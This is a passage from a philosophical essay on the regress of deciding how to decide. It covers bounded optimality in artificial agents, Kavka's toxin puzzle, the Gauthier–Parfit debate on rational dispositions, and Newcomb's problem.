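The act would change only if counting the cost of a rule led the firm to hire a different number of people. Counting the cost can change the act in other cases, as when Savage's gambler stops computing π and guesses instead.

Defenders of optimising sometimes say that the higher levels don't matter, because real people reason through only a few. Mongin answers that an economist who describes people as optimisers has to say what happens at the levels they don't reach. If people fail to optimise there, the theory doesn't describe optimisers. If they optimise there without being aware of it, the economist has to specify decision costs for those levels too, and the regress returns.

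Others reply that every way of deciding leads to a regress, so the regress is no special objection to optimising. Mongin grants the premise but points out that some of these regresses settle. A firm could optimise up to some level and from then on confirm whatever the level below recommended. He admits that such a routine may be grossly inefficient. In the washing machine example, someone who always buys the first machine, and always approves of having done so, has a stable policy that costs her 7 every time. Stability is not enough to make a policy good. Mongin calls his result an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and claims only that optimising is sometimes irrational.

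### One problem that contains all the others

Lipman reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He asks whether economists can consistently assume that people who choose actions imperfectly still choose the best way of deciding. If people find it too hard to work out the best action, it seems arbitrary to assume that they can work out the best way of deciding.

One of Lipman's examples is a choice between $100 and a gamble that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person can see the number, so she has all the information she needs, but she hasn't worked out whether it is prime. Lipman represents this by letting her treat both answers as possible, although one is mathematically impossible. If she gives the number a 0.4 chance of being prime, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 200 = $120 to her. If she could test the number first, she would take the $100 when it was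 prime and the gamble when it wasn't, which is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 200 = $160. The test is therefore worth up to $40 to her. She may not know how long it takes, but she could read a book about algorithms to find out.

Lipman builds up her decision problem in steps:

1. Begin with a set of actions, D₀, and a set of states, S₀, which covers her uncertainty about them. A utility function gives the value she sees in each action in each state.
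2. Form a larger set, D₁, by adding procedures. A procedure performs a computation whose result depends on the state, and then either acts or computes again, depending on the result.
3. Add a further set of states, S₁, for her uncertainty about those procedures, such as how much they cost. Extend the utility function to cover D₁ without changing the values she sees in the original actions.
4. Form D₂ by adding procedures that investigate the enlarged set of states, and continue in the same way.

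He then asks whether this process ever reaches a point where another round adds nothing, which mathematicians call a fixed point. It does if there is a set of options that includes every way she could investigate her uncertainty, and a set of states that covers all her uncertainty about those options.

Going through all the finite levels is not generally enough. A procedure might investigate something at level 0, then at level 1, and so on without end. It belongs to no finite level, so Lipman adds it at a level beyond all of them. He continues through the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers, and proves that the process eventually closes.

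The proof depends on limiting how much a procedure can investigate. Each computation can draw on only a limited number of levels, though the limit may be infinite, and each procedure can produce only a limited number of different histories of results. If the hierarchy is long enough, everything a given procedure draws on lies below some earlier level, so the procedure is already in the set. Without a limit on computations, there might be no fixed point. If every yes-or-no question about the states had its own computation to answer it, there would be at least as many computations as sets of states, and therefore more computations than states, because a set always has more subsets than members. The states could then not cover her uncertainty about all the computations. The finite levels are enough under stricter limits, such as finitely many possible results, a bound on the number of steps,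 and computations that each draw on finitely many levels.

Lipman's series settles and Mongin's does not because Mongin replaces the recommended rule at each level, while Lipman keeps all the earlier options and adds new ones. In Lipman's account, the economist constructs the hierarchy, and the person doesn't have to work through it. She just takes whichever option in the final set looks best to her. Lipman thinks this last assumption is unavoidable, since it is hard to see why she would do anything else.

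In the case of the washing machine, the final set includes buying at once, comparing, planning, estimating whether to plan, and every further way of thinking about these. If comparing seems best to the buyer, she compares. But if she thinks planning will add 10 instead of 3, it will seem to be worth 113 and she will plan, although it is really worth 106. Her choice will still be optimal in Lipman's sense. His theorem shows, as he intended, that the economist's assumption is consistent, but it takes the buyer's impressions as given, so she can't use it to check them. His proof also doesn't show how to construct the final set, and he notes that no procedure can resolve all the uncertainty about itself.

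Thorstad doubts that such enormous hierarchies are very relevant to the problems people face. Lipman can answer that they are part of the economist's model rather than anyone's thinking. But he still has to assume that the buyer has some impression of every option in the final set, including procedures she could never describe.

### Choosing a program in advance

Computer scientists who build artificial agents face the same difficulty, and some of them have answered it by changing what has to be chosen. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that finding the best deliberation for a single decision can be harder than the decision itself. They ask instead which program an agent should run, given the machine it runs on and the situations it is likely to meet. Write l for a program, M for the machine, **E** for the set of possible environments, and p(E) for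 the probability of each. The value of a program is

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × U(the history that l produces when it runs on M in E), summed over all E in **E**,

and an agent is bounded-optimal if it runs a program for which this value is as large as it can be on that machine. The formula is V(D) again, with D limited to programs that M can run. It needs no separate term for the cost of thinking, because U already takes account of whatever happens while the machine is busy.

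A chess program could in principle choose its move by searching every line of play to the end, but in a tournament it would lose on time. Still, at least one of the programs that fit in the computer's memory has the best expected score under tournament conditions. A bounded-optimal program therefore exists, even if nobody can say which one it is.

Russell and Subramanian work out simpler cases in full. Their agent has a stock of decision procedures, each with a running time t and a quality q, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation. If the deadline is known, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If each second reduces the reward by a fixed amount c, it is the single procedure with the highest value of q − ct. The buyer's table uses this second rule, with the total cost of thinking in place of ct.

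When the deadline is uncertain, it may be best to run several procedures in turn and act on the best result available when time runs out. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Procedure A takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, B takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. If they run in that order, A finishes at 2 seconds, B at 7, and C only after the 10 seconds are up. The deadline has a 0.5 chance of falling when only A's answer is ready and a 0.3 chance of falling after B finishes, so the value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running B alone is also worth 0.25, because the benefit of A's early answer exactly offsets the delay to B. If A took only 1 second, running A and then B would be worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is better than running B alone.

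Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into bins. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and the machine has to finish with each one before the next arrives. A letter in the right bin counts as 1 and a letter in the wrong bin as 0, and the machine can reject a letter it can't read. In a simulation, they gave the machine a choice of 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, the slower ones being more accurate. They compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network. Both did best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence did about 7 per cent better with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable, because it usually had some answer ready when the next letter came early.

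### The designer's problem

The sorting machine's designer has already decided how to decide, so the machine doesn't have to. Whether this ends the regress depends on what we wanted from the theory. If we wanted a standard for judging programs, the regress doesn't arise, because whether a program has the highest value on its machine doesn't depend on how anyone came to choose it. Bales made a similar point about act utilitarianism.

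If we wanted advice, the designer now faces the regress, because V(l, M, **E**) leaves out the time she spends looking for l, and she could always look longer. In the mail-sorting case the search is easy. Russell and Subramanian give a method that works for any distribution of deadlines. Its number of steps grows with n²L, where n is the number of procedures and L is their total running time. For 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40, n²L is 1,600 × 820, or about 1.3 million, which is very little for a computer. But someone had already chosen neural networks, built 40 of them and measured their speed and accuracy. The method finds the best sequence of those 40, and a better kind of network may exist.

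Russell and Subramanian show that some of this information can come from experience. Suppose the machine learns procedures from examples, each within ε of the best procedure with the same running time. If it estimates their quality to within ε_q, the program it constructs falls short of the best one by at most ε + 2ε_q. If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, it loses at most 0.04 per letter. These bounds hold only with high probability, and smaller errors require more examples. The result also assumes that the running times and the distribution of deadlines are known, so the designer still has to decide how much to measure and when to stop.

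The designer is still better placed than the buyer, because she thinks once and benefits many times. Suppose that the effort of finding a better sequence is worth as much to her as 10,000 correctly sorted letters, and that the new sequence gains 0.05 of a correctly sorted letter's value on each letter. The gains will make up for her effort after 200,000 letters, or about 23 days at six letters a minute. She doesn't need a precise estimate to see that this is worthwhile for a machine that will run for years. Russell and Subramanian observe that bounded optimality is the same as Good's type II rationality for an agent that will make only one decision in one situation. Such an agent doesn't have the designer's advantage. The buyer can get some of this advantage by looking for a policy for all her purchases, but then she becomes a designer and has to decide how long to spend on the policy.

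Russell and Subramanian also offer a less demanding standard, which they call asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on hard enough problems as any other program does on the original machine. The designer still has to find a program that qualifies, but she doesn't have to find every small improvement.

### What makes it rational to stop

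People do stop deliberating, usually quite soon. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), Lin therefore takes the problem to be explaining what would make it rational to stop at some finite point.

On an externalist view, the buyer is rational to stop thinking if more thought would in fact take more time and effort than it was worth, whether or not she has any reason to think so. This ends the regress, because whether more thought is worthwhile doesn't depend on her having investigated the question. But she also counts as rational if she skips the planning out of laziness and happens to be right. An internalist view requires that stopping be reasonable from her own point of view, which seems closer to what people mean by rationality. However, she may then need a reason to trust her reason for stopping, a reason to trust that one, and so on.

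The internalist can avoid this by denying that every reason has to come from fresh deliberation. The buyer may remember that an hour's comparison has usually been worth the time and that planning the comparison seldom has. That memory supports stopping after the comparison, and recalling it takes almost no effort. A trial could support the doctor's rule in the same way before anyone had examined the theory of trials. But the buyer's memory may mislead her, and she has much less evidence when she faces an unfamiliar choice.

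Jon Elster proposed in 1983 that people should at some level decide to stop deliberating, and that they can do this by satisficing. Thorstad agrees that people should often act without more deliberation but doesn't think satisficing explains why. The woman booking a hotel room could still deliberate about her price limit, the order in which to look at rooms, and whether to relax her conditions if no room meets them. Acting without deliberation also doesn't guarantee her a satisfactory room.

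Thorstad proposes to judge both a choice and the way of making it directly by their consequences, as global consequentialists judge acts and characters. A room is rational to book if no other room has higher expected utility, and a way of choosing a room is rational if no other way has higher expected utility, counting the effort of choosing. Simon had tied the two together, writing that behaviour is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation", but on Thorstad's view appropriate deliberation can lead to an irrational choice.

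He illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5, because they use a shortcut and don't check the result. Suppose that such shortcuts give the right answer 95 times in 100, that checking always catches a mistake, and that a mistake is ten times as bad as the effort of checking. The five mistakes in 100 answers are then as bad as 50 checks, so someone who can't tell the hard cases from the easy ones does better to check nothing than to check all 100. Her answer about the ball is still wrong, and on Thorstad's view it is also irrational, even though her policy on checking is rational. Simon's formula would count the answer as rational if the shortcut was an appropriate way to deliberate. Most people withdraw the answer as soon as someone points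 out the mistake, which is easier to understand if they think the answer itself is at fault.

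## Useful dispositions and the acts they produce, 1960 to 2001

Some useful ways of deciding lead people to knowingly do things that are bad for them, whereas the person who gets the price of the ball wrong doesn't notice her mistake. The doctor could improve rule A by adding an exception for allergies, but someone who benefits from never giving in to threats can't add an exception for threats that are too harmful to resist, because people would then make those threats.

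In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) describes many ways to gain by being unable to yield. In one example, a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. Unless the seller has already made a similar commitment, he has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The seller might still pay the third person to cancel the bet, so the buyer should bet with someone who is hard to reach.

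People can also gain by damaging their own ability to think or act. Schelling writes that it may be "perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational", and suggests that a man could evade extortion by drugging his brain or by breaking the hand he uses to sign cheques.

The buyer can easily justify refusing to pay more, because the bet has made refusal the cheaper option. The man with the broken hand can't sign, so he has nothing to justify. It is harder to say whether an act is rational when the agent is free to do something better and only her own disposition, a lasting tendency to act in a certain way, keeps her from doing it.

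### A million dollars for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) devised a case in which all the benefit comes from an intention and none from the act. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, before you are due to drink, and you may keep it even if you then change your mind.

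Suppose you would put up with the illness for $10,000. The payoffs are then as follows.

| | You drink | You don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intended to at midnight | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You didn't intend to | −$10,000 | $0 |

Whatever happened at midnight, you do better in the afternoon by not drinking. You know this tonight, and if you plan to change your mind, you don't really intend to drink. The contract also rules out devices like Schelling's. You may not hire a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, sign an agreement to give everything you own to a political party you dislike, or have a hypnotist implant the intention.

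Kavka concludes that our intentions are only partly under our control. If an intention were a command you gave yourself, you could just give the command at midnight. He thinks an intention is a disposition to act, which rests on reasons for the act. You have an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. People usually judge an intention both by its effects and by whether the intended act is rational. Here those standards conflict, so you have to give up the rational intention, the rational act, or your correct belief that you can get the money without drinking. Rudy-Hiller notes in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (2019) that philosophers still disagree about exactly what prevents people from forming such intentions.

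### Two farmers

Kavka assumes that by the afternoon you would have no reason to drink. From 1975 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a good reason for having a disposition can make it rational to act on that disposition. His favourite example, which he adapts from Hume in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), is about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The farmer whose crops ripen first needs help, and his neighbour will help only if she expects him to help her in return. He doesn't care about her, and he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so his reputation no longer matters to him.

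Suppose each farmer gets 6 by harvesting alone, receiving help adds 5, and giving it subtracts 3. If they help each other, each gets 8. If she helps him and he leaves without helping her, he gets 11 and she gets 3. Once she has helped him, his best option is to leave. She can foresee this, so she doesn't help, and both get 6.

The farmer could get 8 if he could sincerely assure her that he will return her help. He can't fake sincerity, because he is a poor liar and she is a good judge of it. But he can't sincerely assure her that he will do something he expects to have sufficient reason not to do. If he always chooses the act with the best consequences from that moment on, he has to settle for 6, although he wants his life to go as well as possible. Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons.

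In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) Gauthier made this into a general theory. A disposition is rational if the agent can expect to do best by having it, and an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition. Parfit calls this theory G in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, which he finished in 1994 and published in 2001. He contrasts it with S, the ordinary self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if it has the best expected results for the agent.

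The farmer would do better still if he only seemed trustworthy. Gauthier answered that people are too "translucent" to gain from this, because others can often tell what they intend. Suppose the neighbour sees through a false assurance with probability q and always believes a sincere one. The farmer gets 11(1 − q) + 6q = 11 − 5q on average by lying and 8 by being sincere, so sincerity is better only if q is greater than 0.6. Parfit grants that people don't gain from deception, because he thinks Gauthier's view fails even so.

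### The threat over a coconut

Parfit imagines two men on a desert island, each of whom can tell what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb and has become disposed to carry out his threats, hoping to enslave the second man. The second man can stay free only by becoming disposed to ignore threats, and he does. He should now be safe, since there is no point in threatening someone who is sure to ignore it. But in a momentary lapse, the man with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless the second man gives him a coconut.

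Parfit finds three versions of Gauthier's view, which differ about when it is rational to act on a disposition:

- (A) It is rational if we acquired the disposition because we reasonably believed that doing so would make our lives go better.
- (B) It is rational if we have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition did make our lives go better.
- (C) It is rational if we have reason to believe that having the disposition is making our lives go better now.

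The man had good reason to become a threat-ignorer, so (A) implies that it is rational for him to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this but later moved to (B), which allows the man to give up the coconut because he now knows that his disposition has turned out badly.

Parfit then changes the story so that the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition has now made his life go better on the whole, even if it kills him today, so (B) implies that he should keep the coconut. But a rescue party has just landed on the beach, and the man will soon be free if he gives in. Parfit sees no reason for him to die for a disposition just because it once saved his life.

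Gauthier argued that any exception to the man's disposition to ignore threats, even one for disastrous threats, might have made the disposition less useful when he acquired it. Parfit points out that allowing exceptions would also damage Gauthier's case for keeping promises, since people could make similar exceptions to promise-keeping.

Version (C) gives a sensible answer about the coconut, because ignoring threats is no longer useful. But its result for the farmer is awkward. Being trustworthy benefits him while he is asking for help. A week later it only leaves him 3 worse off, and he would gain by losing the disposition just long enough to get away to Florida.

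| | Coconut, if the disposition has never helped him | Coconut, if it once saved his life | A promise he could safely break |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Reasonably acquired | Keep it and die | Keep it and die | Keep the promise |
| (B) Has paid overall | May give it up | Keep it and die | Keep the promise |
| (C) Pays now | May give it up | May give it up | Break the promise |

Gauthier needs a version of his view that lets the man give up the coconut in both stories and still supports keeping the promise. He might say that a trustworthy person is unable to break her promise, and that an act she is unable to do can't be rational for her. Parfit replies that a threat-ignorer might also find that he can't bring himself to give up the coconut. The strength of his disposition may excuse him from some criticism, but doesn't make it rational to let himself be blown up. In the sense that matters here,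 people could have acted otherwise if nothing but their own desires or dispositions stopped them.

### The man who drugs himself

In Parfit's other example, Schelling's Case, a man's disposition is still useful when he acts on it. A robber threatens to start killing the man's children unless he unlocks his safe. Even if the man unlocks it, the robber may kill the whole family to avoid getting caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can see that threats are now useless and that the man is in no state to call the police, so he has less reason to kill anyone.

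Taking the drug is clearly rational. But while the man is insane, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Since his insanity is protecting the family at that moment, even (C) implies that these acts are rational, as long as they do less harm than the insanity prevents.

Gauthier accepted that the acts were rational, and argued that any theory should agree, because the man's crazy behaviour convinces the robber. Parfit therefore adds to the case that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts then achieves nothing, but on Gauthier's view it is still rational. Parfit remarks that even Hume required a rational agent to be trying to achieve his aims, and this man could be trying to frustrate his own.

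Gauthier also said that "rationality" was a technical term in the debate, so it mattered little if his verdict sounded odd. Parfit answered that he himself had been using the word in its ordinary sense, and that Gauthier had claimed to show that ordinary ideas about rationality were sometimes mistaken. Gauthier can't show this by giving the word a new meaning. If G is only a stipulation about how to use "rational", it doesn't even conflict with S.

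A defender of G could apply it only to dispositions to choose and deny that a madman chooses anything. That would deal with the manuscripts example but not the coconut example, because the man on the island may be thinking clearly.

### What the self-interest theory already implies

Gauthier argued for G partly by claiming that people do better if they accept it. He assumed that people who accept S would always choose the act that was best for them, and so would miss the benefits of being trustworthy. Parfit replied that acquiring a disposition is itself an act. If becoming trustworthy would be best for the farmer, S implies that he should do so if he can. S also implies that the other man should take the drug. S and G therefore have the same implications about which dispositions to acquire, and differ only on whether the resulting acts are rational. Railton took a similar position on morality,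 holding that Juan ought to have the character that leads him to make the wrong trip.

On this view, the farmer can't always act rationally. If he stays untrustworthy, he irrationally fails to acquire a valuable disposition. If he becomes trustworthy, he will act irrationally next week when he helps his neighbour. Under S, becoming trustworthy is better, because he ends up with 8 instead of 6. Parfit doesn't think it is an objection to S that people can't always do what it requires. They can still do the best they can, which sometimes means making themselves disposed to act irrationally. Richard Chappell later drew on Parfit's argument in a dispute with Yudkowsky about Newcomb's problem.

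Gauthier answered this in his writing on nuclear deterrence, claiming that people can't form an intention to retaliate if they believe that retaliating would be irrational. The toxin puzzle gives this claim some support. But the drug shows that people can sometimes acquire a disposition to do what they think irrational. Drugs and hypnosis have drawbacks, though, and it would be easier if the farmer believed that keeping his word was rational. Parfit doubts that the farmer could believe this just because the belief would be useful. Trying would be rather like trying to intend to drink the toxin. But Parfit grants, for the sake of argument, that people might do better if they believed G.

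### Choosing a theory by its effects

Gauthier originally argued from S to G. According to S, it is rational to do whatever is best for us. Believing G would be best for us, so it is rational to give up S and believe G. He concluded that G is the true theory. Shelly Kagan raised an objection to this in a letter to Parfit:

1. Suppose S is true. G is incompatible with S, so G is false.
2. Suppose instead that S is false. G might then be true, but it gets no support from the fact that S implies we should believe it, because it doesn't matter what a false theory implies we should believe.
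3. Either way, the argument fails to show that G is true.

Kagan's objection leaves open whether G is true for some other reason. Gauthier later dropped S as a starting point and argued directly that we should accept G, still mainly because we would do better if we did. Parfit replies that this argument now needs the premise that acts are rational if it is in our interests to believe they are. Gauthier himself had rejected that premise, saying that if a demon rewarded people for certain beliefs about rationality, those beliefs could still be false. Parfit supposes that the demon rewards people for believing that only acts done by someone called Bertie who is wearing a pink bow tie are rational. Everyone would have a reason to acquire this belief without having any evidence for it. Even without demons, two people might benefit from contradictory beliefs, which couldn't both be true.

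So the good effects of believing a theory of rationality give us a practical reason to get ourselves to believe it, but no reason to think it true. A patient who will recover faster if he expects to recover is in the same position. Gauthier wanted to show that keeping promises is rational. He could settle for the weaker claim that it is useful to believe this, but then the belief might be only a useful illusion. It wouldn't help him to say that theories of rationality are neither true nor false. Parfit points out that people who say this still need to make sense of accepting one theory and denying another, so Parfit could restate his objection in those terms.

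Gauthier thought G had another advantage because it avoids some cases in which being rational is a curse. Parfit answers that any good theory should allow for such cases. If somebody rewarded bad reasoning about evidence, reasoning well would be a curse. We could avoid that result by defining good reasoning as whatever reasoning is rewarded, but this wouldn't make crazy reasoning any better.

### Intending to retaliate

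Gauthier's argument about deterrence doesn't depend on the benefits of believing G. Suppose that a country can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, and that if an attack came anyway, retaliation would only cause more useless deaths. Gauthier held that if it is rational to form the intention, it is also rational to carry it out. The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, accepted that forming the intention may be right but denied that retaliating would be. Gauthier replied that people who accept a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis saw no inconsistency, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts.

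Parfit adds that the policy can work without the acts. If deterrence works, nobody retaliates. The farmer expects to help his neighbour, but she helps him because of his disposition, and the work he does for her later is an unwelcome side effect. A patient can likewise take a drug that causes nausea without thinking that the nausea is good for him.

By 1994 Gauthier was comparing whole courses of action. The farmer can give a sincere assurance and later break it, but he can't plan to do both, because a sincere assurance requires intending to keep it. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and then help, which gets him 8 instead of 6. On Gauthier's account, the farmer has a reason to help because helping is part of that course. The same argument would lead you to drink the toxin, since intending to drink it and then drinking it is worth $990,000, and doing neither is worth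 nothing.

This explains what the farmer should plan, but a week later he is choosing only whether to help. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, identifies and rejects a principle that would connect the plan to the act, namely that if it is rational to intend to do something in certain circumstances, it is rational to do it when they arise, whatever one then prefers. Levy argues that the million dollars is a reason to intend to drink but not to drink, because drinking earns nothing. He also considers whether the intention might count as a promise to yourself. Even if it did, you would have made it for your own benefit, and by the afternoon you would benefit more by breaking it. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, also criticises similar attempts by Gauthier and Edward McClennen to connect rational intention with rational action.

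Gauthier limited which plans a person should carry out. According to MacIntosh (2013), one of his principles in 1994 was that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect to end up worse off than if you had never formed it. The farmer passes this test, and so do you if you drink the toxin. Someone whose deterrent threat has failed does not pass if carrying it out would only harm her further, though Gauthier had earlier defended carrying out such threats. But like (B), the test compares the agent's life with what it would have been without the intention or disposition, so it still allows the man on the island to keep his coconut if ignoring threats once saved his life. Gauthier also conceded that, because people deliberate at different times, no account of their reasons can guarantee that acting on those reasons will make their lives go best.

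### Starting from the person, or changing her preferences

Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, traces the dispute to a disagreement about where a theory of rationality should begin. In defending S, Parfit begins with the aim that one's life should go well, and judges acts and dispositions separately by how well they serve it. On this approach, there is no reason to expect a good disposition always to produce good acts. Gauthier relies on what Darwall calls the Inheritance Principle, that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, so are her choices. The principle is more plausible if we begin with an ideal of the rational person and count acts as rational because she would do them.

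Gauthier's argument is vulnerable because he too judges an agent's dispositions by how well they serve her interests, and Parfit can apply the same standard directly to her acts. Darwall sketches a Kantian alternative, in which the principles of rational conduct are those that would guide an ideally self-determining being. Such a theory might support keeping promises, but not because being trustworthy serves the agent's interests.

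MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, keeps the link between rational intention and rational action but defends it differently, partly because of an objection by Mark Vorobej. Vorobej argues that the best disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but the best one afterwards is not to. So even if acts inherit their rationality from dispositions, retaliating after an attack is irrational. And if nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, it was irrational to intend to retaliate in the first place.

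MacIntosh thinks that both sides have wrongly treated the agent's preferences as fixed. If having different preferences would better satisfy her present ones, she should change them. Someone who wants only to minimise harm should come to prefer retaliating if she is attacked, because having that preference deters the enemy. If the enemy attacks anyway, she will do what she then most prefers, as the ordinary theory of rational choice requires. She will have no reason to change back, because by her new preferences that would make things worse. This view doesn't imply that the drugged man's acts are rational, since he still wants to preserve the manuscripts he is burning.

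Lewis had considered a similar idea in a footnote, that to form an intention you might have to give yourself a desire that would make it rational to carry the intention out. He replied that if this desire doesn't fit with your other desires, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense, because it doesn't serve your desires as a whole. In the toxin case, you might need only an odd wish to be ill for a day. But a person who hates useless killing would have to change a great deal before retaliation fitted with the rest of what she wanted. By her original preferences, it was right to make that change but would still be wrong to retaliate, which is what Lewis said about the intention and the act.

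## Newcomb's problem and the demand that rational agents win, from 1969

The farmer's neighbour helps him only if she expects him to help her in return. The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle that reduces such cases to a prediction and a choice, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers.

A being that almost always predicts people's choices correctly has set out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The being put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would one-box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would two-box. Nothing you do now can change what is in the box.

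Nozick noted that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide about evenly over what it is, and that many on each side think the other side is being silly. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0 per cent chose both boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one.

### Two ways to calculate

The payoffs are as follows.

| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
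|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the act whose performance is the best evidence of a good outcome. You therefore weight each payoff by its probability given that you perform the act. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make, the expected values are

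- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

and you should take one box. The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this good. One-boxing has the higher value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

According to causal decision theory, you should choose the act you expect to cause the best outcome. Let x be the probability that the million is already in the box. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000x and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000x + $1,000. Your choice doesn't affect what is in the box, so x is the same in both cases, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever x is.

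Causal decision theory looks better in other cases. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines a study in which 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10 per cent of those who don't. Researchers then discover a gene that causes both the abscesses and a liking for gum. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die, against 99 per cent of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing gum lowers the risk in both groups, so you should chew it. But if you don't know whether you have the gene, chewing is evidence that you do, and evidential decision theory seems to recommend not chewing. Some of its defenders answer that you would notice your craving for gum before you chose, and that chewing would then give you no further evidence about your genes.

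Nozick asked one-boxers to explain why they take the evidence into account in his problem but ignore it in cases like this one. Yudkowsky answers by imagining that people could bind themselves in advance. Someone who accepts causal decision theory would, if she could, bind herself before the prediction to take one box, because this would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. She would have no reason to bind herself to avoid gum, because doing so can't change her genes. So the two problems differ even by causal standards, if she considers them early enough. But once the predictor has gone, she will still want to take both boxes.

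### Riches for the irrational

One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answers for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about whether to have a million. There was no million available when they chose, because the riches were "reserved for the irrational". He calls the money a pre-reward, since the predictor awards it before anyone has done anything irrational.

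Lewis didn't expect this to convince one-boxers, and he argued that it shouldn't. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to make the choice that evidential decision theory condemns. If that choice is one-boxing, the announcement makes one-boxing excellent evidence of a million, so evidential decision theory recommends it. The same is true of two-boxing. Either way, the theory recommends the choice it condemns, which is a contradiction. A predictor can therefore openly reward choices that are irrational by the causal standard, but not choices that are irrational by the evidential standard. Lewis called the result a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently go on believing that foreseeable riches are a sign of rational choice, and two-boxers can consistently deny it.

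One-boxers can't settle the dispute by pointing to their expected return of $990,000. The philosopher Ian Wells observes in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that an act's expected return, in this sense, is the same thing as its evidential expected value, so anyone who assumes that rational people maximise it is assuming that evidential decision theory is true.

James Joyce defended two-boxing in a 1999 book with a conversation between Irene, who turns down the $1,000 and has a million, and Rachel, who takes the $1,000 and has nothing else. Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were more like Irene. Rachel can admit that she does, because people like Irene find a million waiting for them. But she is wishing for Irene's options, and she can still think that Irene should have taken the extra $1,000.

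### Winning as the test

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), Yudkowsky quotes this conversation and sides with Irene. He begins from the demand that "Rational agents should WIN", where winning means getting whatever one cares about, including the happiness of other people. He thinks decision theorists should find out who ends up with the money and revise their idea of what is reasonable to fit. Instead, he says, they decide what is reasonable first and then explain why reasonable people end up poor.

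Yudkowsky calls a fixed way of reasoning a "ritual of cognition", and he thinks people should drop any ritual that loses. He denies that a one-boxer must hold the absurd belief that she can affect a box the predictor has already filled or left empty. He says she can just take one box. He also raises the stakes by asking readers to imagine that their daughter has a disease that is 90 per cent fatal, that the transparent box holds a serum with a 20 per cent chance of curing her, and that the opaque box may hold one with a 95 per cent chance. He expects that they would then very much want the "reasonable" choice to be taking one box, and he thinks this shows that their idea of what is reasonable needs to change.

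He also proposes as a test that a rational person never envies someone else's "mere choices". Envying a person's genes or upbringing makes sense because you can't copy them, but Rachel could have made the same choice as Irene, for any reason or none.

The argument so far treats a way of deciding as an instrument whose only value is V(D). In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky considers an agent who cares about reasoning causally for its own sake. Judged before the prediction, being a one-boxer is worth $990,000 and being a two-boxer $11,000, so she gives up $979,000 to keep her way of reasoning. If it is worth more than that to her, she has made no error, just as the doctor made none if she really cared about practising by rule A. Probably few two-boxers are like this. Lewis wanted the money and took both boxes because he thought it would get him $1,000 more, so the charge that he was clinging to a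 ritual doesn't describe his reasons. Yudkowsky recognises that some two-boxers believe they are doing their best to win, and to answer them he needs an argument that the comparison with one-boxers is fair.

### Rewards for decisions, whatever the reasons

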